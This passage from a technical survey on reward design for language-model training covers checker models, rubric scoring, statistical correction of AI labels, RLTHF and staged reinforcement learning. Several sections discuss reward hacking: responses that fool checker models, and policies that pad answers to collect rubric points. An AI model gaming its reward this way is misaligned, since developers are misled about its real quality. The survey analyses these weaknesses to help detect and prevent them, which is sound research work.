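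Larger checkers were usually harder to fool, but not always. The two models with 72 billion parameters had very different weaknesses, and the 3-billion-parameter xVerify was more robust than either. xVerify gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and Huang's team thinks reasoning gives a misleading response more opportunity to influence the checker. The checkers also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. When the team trained a policy with xVerify, the policy's average reward stayed within 0.004 of the average based on GPT-4o's verdicts.

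The team recommends using rules alone where they reliably accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Elsewhere, it recommends the hybrid, preferably with a checker that gives its verdict directly. A developer can test the checker against the tricks in the table before training starts, at almost no cost, but a checker that passes could still be fooled by tricks nobody has thought of.

Some developers are willing to run a checker much larger than the policy. The best results in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* came from using gpt-oss-120b to check answers from policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which made the checker at least 15 times as large. RLVR removes the reward model in principle, but when answers are too complicated for rules to check, developers again have to decide how large the grader should be.

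### Rubrics for tasks that are only partly checkable

Medical advice has no single correct answer, but some of its qualities are easy to check, such as whether the response tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. A rubric lists such criteria for a prompt, and a judge marks each one separately. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics, gives points for desirable content and subtracts them for undesirable content:

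score = points from all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and subtracts 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that advises emergency care and recommends the dose scores (5 − 4)/8, or 12.5%. Without the dose it would score 62.5%.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses another formula, which gives credit for avoiding undesirable content and adds those points to the total. The two responses then score 5/12 (42%) and 9/12 (75%). The gap shrinks from 50 points to 33, and an empty response scores 33% instead of 0. Developers who train on such scores have to watch these details, because they change which responses the policy learns to produce.

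Small checks have a statistical advantage over one overall verdict. If a judge scores ten equally weighted criteria and makes random errors on each 10% of the time, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is about a third as large as for a single yes-or-no verdict with the same error rate. Errors that the criteria share, such as giving credit for a vague mention, don't cancel.

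A rubric can also miss things, and because most criteria reward the presence of something, a policy can often gain points by adding material. In HealthBench, 76.1% of criteria reward the presence of something and 22.5% reward the absence of something. In the other rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined, the figures were 90.2% and 8.6%. The problems the paper found with those rubrics also appeared with HealthBench but were smaller, which fits the idea that a better balance of criteria helps.

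### Who writes the criteria, and how well they work

Experts can write a separate rubric for each prompt, as in the Mercor project described earlier. If each rubric takes an hour at Mercor's average rate of $111, rubrics for 10,000 prompts cost $1.1 million. Like a reference answer, a rubric remains usable when the policy changes. For one subset of HealthBench, several medical professionals have also confirmed the criteria, which adds to the cost but makes the grades less noisy.

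The cheaper alternative is to write one list of general criteria and apply it to every prompt. Motwani and colleagues built a list of 13 criteria for health conversations and used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. They compared their method with the *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) method, in which a judge reads the response and the whole rubric and returns a single score between 0 and 1.

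Motwani's method, Rubric Curriculum RL, instead compares responses in pairs on each criterion separately and introduces the criteria one at a time, at regular intervals. Each new criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. The team chose this schedule after training story-writing policies on single criteria. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

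| Training method | Gain on all of HealthBench | Gain on the confirmed subset |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Separate rubric for each prompt | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Gradually added criteria, scored separately | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Gradually added criteria, compared in pairs | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Adding the criteria gradually accounted for most of the improvement over *Rubrics as Rewards*, and comparing responses in pairs added little. Pairwise comparison mattered much more in creative writing. On a set of fiction prompts, the policy won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model when trained with the full method, 55.7% without pairs, and 69.6% with pairs but without adding the criteria gradually. The team's explanation is that a judge can reliably score a definite question, such as whether a response lists the side effects of a treatment, but needs a second story to compare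 against when judging whether a plot is clear.

Comparing responses in pairs also requires more judgments. With 8 responses per prompt and all 13 criteria in use, the judge makes 364 comparisons per prompt, compared with 104 judgments if it marks each response on each criterion separately. A developer who can phrase most of the criteria as definite questions can therefore avoid much of the judging.

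The health results probably overstate what a general list can do. Motwani's team drew its 13 criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so the policy trained on something close to a summary of the test's marking scheme. A developer without such a benchmark would need another source of criteria.

The results for fiction also vary with the order of the criteria. In three further runs with different orders, the win rate ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% on the fiction prompts and from 51.4% to 72.1% on a second writing benchmark. The run with the lowest win rate on that benchmark had the highest Elo rating of the three. Differences of a few points between rubric methods on writing tasks are therefore hard to interpret.

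## How should human labels, AI labels and automatic graders be combined?

Most developers need more than one source of reward, because automatic graders cover only some prompts and an AI labeller repeats mistakes that developers can detect only by asking people. A sensible division is to use graders where they work, have a model label most of the other comparisons, and spend the human budget on finding and correcting that model's errors.

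### What a small human sample can measure

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error with n random labels is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). A margin of 5 percentage points requires 385 human labels, which cost $385 to $3,850 at $1 to $10 each. A million AI labels would give the AI judge's rate to within 0.1 points, but no number of them would reveal the human rate, because more labels reduce random error but not bias.

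Human and AI labels are more useful together, because a small sample of human labels can be used to correct the AI judge's bias. Suppose an AI judge compares 100,000 pairs of answers and picks the longer one 68% of the time. People then label a random 385 of those pairs and pick the longer answer 56% of the time. On the same 385 pairs, the judge picks it 66% of the time, which is 10 points too high. The corrected estimate of how often people would pick the longer answer across all 100,000 pairs is therefore 68 − 10 = 58%.

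Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which for this case is:

estimate = λ · (average AI label on pairs without human labels) + average of (human label − λ · AI label) on pairs with both

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, so the choice of λ affects only the random error.

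With plenty of AI labels and the best λ, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between AI and human labels. If people and the AI judge each pick the longer answer about half the time, ρ is twice their agreement rate, minus 1. The first three rows below use the agreement rates that Lee's team measured for PaLM 2.

| Agreement between AI and human labels | Human labels saved | Human labels needed for a 5-point margin |
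|---|---|---|
| 69.1% (helpfulness) | 15% | 329 |
| 72.1% (harmlessness) | 20% | 310 |
| 78.0% (summaries) | 31% | 264 |
| 85.4% | 50% | 192 |

Noise in the human labels limits how many of them a judge can save. Ouyang's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. By the same reasoning, at that level of agreement, even a judge that knew exactly what share of people preferred each response would save only about 45% of the labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) cites a related proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no unbiased correction can more than halve the number of reference labels needed to check the model's accuracy.

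The saving can be smaller still. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) combined 100 to 500 human labels with 1,000 or 2,000 AI labels. AI and human preferences were only weakly correlated, and the standard correction barely reduced the error. A version that first predicted where the AI would agree with people, and relied on it only there, did much better. So the main reason to collect the human sample is to remove the bias, which was 10 points in the example, and any saving on human labels is secondary.

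### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied the same idea to DPO. People label a small share of the pairs, the AI labels all of them, and the policy trains on:

loss = average loss with AI labels − weighted average of (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels) on pairs with both

If the AI labels favour long answers, the first term pushes the policy towards writing longer answers. The second term estimates how much of that push comes from differences between the AI and human labels, and removes it.

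The weights matter when the human labels come from an older dataset of responses that a different model wrote. Each pair's weight is the probability that the current model would write those two responses, divided by the probability that the older model would. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so small differences compound. If the current model gives every token a 2% higher probability than the older model does, a pair of 100-token responses gets a weight of about 52, so a few pairs can dominate the correction. Having people label the current model's responses avoids the problem, because every weight is then 1.

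The team proved an upper bound on the policy's shortfall in reward. One term of the bound shrinks as AI labels accumulate, and another is proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is how often the AI disagrees with people. Reducing disagreement from 40% to 10% therefore lowers the second term as much as quadrupling the human labels.

In most of the tests, the team simulated an AI labeller by reversing 40% of the reference labels at random, then restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. In the last row of the table, Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supplied labels in place of human annotators. The figures are win rates against an opponent that differs between tasks.

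| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | Reference labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from two models | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These results are weaker evidence for the method than they appear. The first three rows reverse labels at random, which doesn't favour any kind of response, so they test the method on noise rather than the bias it was designed to handle. The last row is more realistic, but it includes no human labels.

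The comparison also lacks a policy trained on the human labels alone, and such a policy could have done well. If a label counts as 1 when it favours the first response and 0 otherwise, the variance of a human label is at most 0.25. The difference between an AI label and a human one is 1 or −1 on 40% of the pairs and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.40. By this rough measure, the correction has more random error than the human labels alone, and it starts to help only when disagreement falls below about 25%. The two models in the last row disagreed on 38% of pairs.

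Giving the human labels more weight should help. In Xia's other method, which trains on new responses as the policy generates them, it raised the win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 77.6% but made almost no difference on dialogue. A developer who tries either method should also train on the human labels alone, which takes little compute, to check whether the AI labels help.

### Choosing which comparisons people label

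A developer can also send each pair to whichever labeller is likely to do better. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, while a person is right on 90% and 70%. Sending 1,000 easy pairs to people rather than the AI would lose 50 correct labels. Sending 1,000 hard pairs to people would gain 150, at about $6.70 per extra correct label if a human label costs $1. The developer has to estimate these accuracies for each type of prompt from a sample that both people and the AI have labelled.

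Correct labels also vary in how much information they give the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun show that the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins, and grows as the responses differ more in the features the reward model uses. A pair with p = 50% carries about 25 times as much information as a similar pair with p = 99%.

The survey describes one model in which an annotator's skill, β, multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. When two responses are nearly equal, the information in a label is proportional to β², so an expert who costs ten times as much as an ordinary annotator is worth hiring only if their β is more than about 3.2 times as high. This assumes that experts and ordinary annotators have the same preferences and differ only in how noisy their labels are.

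*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used human labels to decide where AI labels were needed. Annotators labelled a varied set of pairs, using search engines and language models as aids but making the final judgement themselves. The team tested a reward model on these pairs and then searched a large pool for pairs similar to each one. They retrieved eight if the reward model got the human-labelled pair wrong, four if it gave the right answer a probability of 60%, and one if it gave 95%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

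Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs, and an automatic stage with no further human labels brought the total to 26 million. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Better data can evidently make up for a large difference in size. But the new models were also built on newer base models and trained on far more pairs, so the human steering doesn't explain all of the improvement.

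### Having people correct doubtful AI labels

*RLTHF* uses a reward model to find the AI labels that are most likely to be wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following short written criteria.
2. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. The developer sorts the pairs by r(chosen) − r(rejected). A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern in the data. A negative one means that the reward model disagrees with a label it has just trained on.
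4. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative differences, and people label the next pairs in the order.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times by default, and on the AI labels that look safe. The process then starts again from step 3.

The team ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then relabelled the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 of its 161,000 pairs. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%.

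If a quarter of the labels were wrong, having people label a random 6% of the pairs would correct only about 1.5% of all labels. Even if every label they checked had been wrong, the direct gain would have been 6 points, so most of the 15-point gain must have come from the reward model applying the corrections to similar pairs.

The claim that 6–7% of the human effort matches full human annotation is weaker than it sounds, because cleaned labels served as the human answers throughout. The team made them by training a reward model on all the original human labels and reversing those that differed from its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summary data. The cleaned labels are much more consistent than real annotators' labels, and producing them took the entire human dataset. Accuracy near 90% would probably be impossible against single human labels as noisy as Ouyang's.

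The next table shows how often policies trained with DPO on each set of labels beat the starting policy, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, cleaned | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

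RLTHF did best on both datasets, but cleaning alone added 4.7 points on HH-RLHF. In real use, RLTHF would send annotators the pairs they find hardest, where single labels are least reliable. Paying three people to label each of those pairs would raise the annotation cost to 18–21% of that of labelling every pair once. That would still be a large saving if the method works as well on real labels.

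The human labels were necessary in these experiments. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds without human input raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7%. Adding human labels without repeating them, while keeping the doubtful AI labels, gave 75.8%, so a few thousand corrections are easily outweighed by many wrong labels.

### Several rewards in one training run

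Different kinds of prompt can also have different rewards within one run. *Nemotron-Cascade* trains its policies in five stages of reinforcement learning:

| Stage | Main source of reward |
|---|---|
| General helpfulness | Learned reward model |
| Explicit instructions | Checks on the stated requirements |
| Mathematics | Rules that check the final answer |
| Competitive programming | Running the program on tests |
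| Software engineering | Assessment of the proposed repair |

NVIDIA's team separated the stages partly because the graders run at different speeds. Checking a mathematical answer is orders of magnitude faster than running code, so in a mixed batch each policy update would have to wait for the slowest grader. Separate stages also let the team choose the response length and other settings for each kind of task.

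The order of the stages also matters. The helpfulness stage came first because its less wordy responses also help with reasoning. The later stages rarely lowered scores on earlier tasks. Compared with its scores before reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter policy gained 17.9 points on ArenaHard, 19.4 on IFEval, 7.3 on AIME 2025 and 14.4 on LiveCodeBench v6 over the whole sequence. This comparison doesn't show that separate stages work better than mixing the same prompts together.

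DeepSeek did almost the reverse with R1, mixing its prompts and adding preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. Both companies limited how long they optimised the policy against a learned reward model. An advantage of NVIDIA's order is that the later graders don't reward flaws the reward model missed, though they may not remove those flaws either.

### What stays with people

The best evidence supports using human labels to audit the judge, since only human labels can show how far a judge departs from people. The audit needs a random sample. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of all pairs but on 45% of the doubtful ones. A developer who audits it with labels from a scheme like RLTHF, which sends people the doubtful pairs, will conclude that it is wrong almost half the time. The simplest solution is to set aside a few hundred random pairs for people to label. *Metric Match* (2026) instead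 chooses the items to label so that the sample reflects how well the judge's scores match human scores overall. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the statistical correction to model rankings in which earlier results influence which models people compare next.

Labels used to train a judge also can't give a fair measure of its errors. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid reserving labels only for this measurement by training several models, each on most of the labels, and measuring each model's errors on the labels it didn't see.

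People also write the principles and rubrics, or at least approve them, as with Anthropic's 16 principles and the criteria in RLTHF's prompts. The experiments described here don't compare human criteria with model-written ones, so they are weak evidence that people must write them. But somebody has to decide what the policy is for, and a cheap check can show whether the criteria reflect that decision. RLTHF has people label fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those where the AI labels seem most reliable. If people disagree with the AI even on these pairs, the developer should rewrite the criteria.

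Collecting more labels doesn't settle disagreements about values. If 60% of people want blunt advice and 40% want gentle advice, more labels only measure the split more precisely. PRISM, which has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, records who gave each answer so that researchers can study such differences. Liu, Shi and Sun leave open whether to use an average preference, a subgroup's preference or a compromise.

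*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains models to handle private information, has two to six people per prompt pick the better response, mark whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and explain why. These notes can guide a judge that scores new responses to the same prompt, or train a generative reward model to score responses to other prompts. The explanations also show whether annotators disagree about the facts or about what should stay private.

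New subjects need fresh human labels too. A judge's bias on chat is a poor guide to its bias on tax advice, and the weights in Xia's method adjust for a change in the model that wrote the responses, but not for a change of subject. A separate sample of 385 human labels for each of ten new subjects would cost $3,850 to $38,500. That could be more than the cost of the AI labels being checked, since a million of them would cost up to $10,000 at the $0.01 or less per judgement that *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives.
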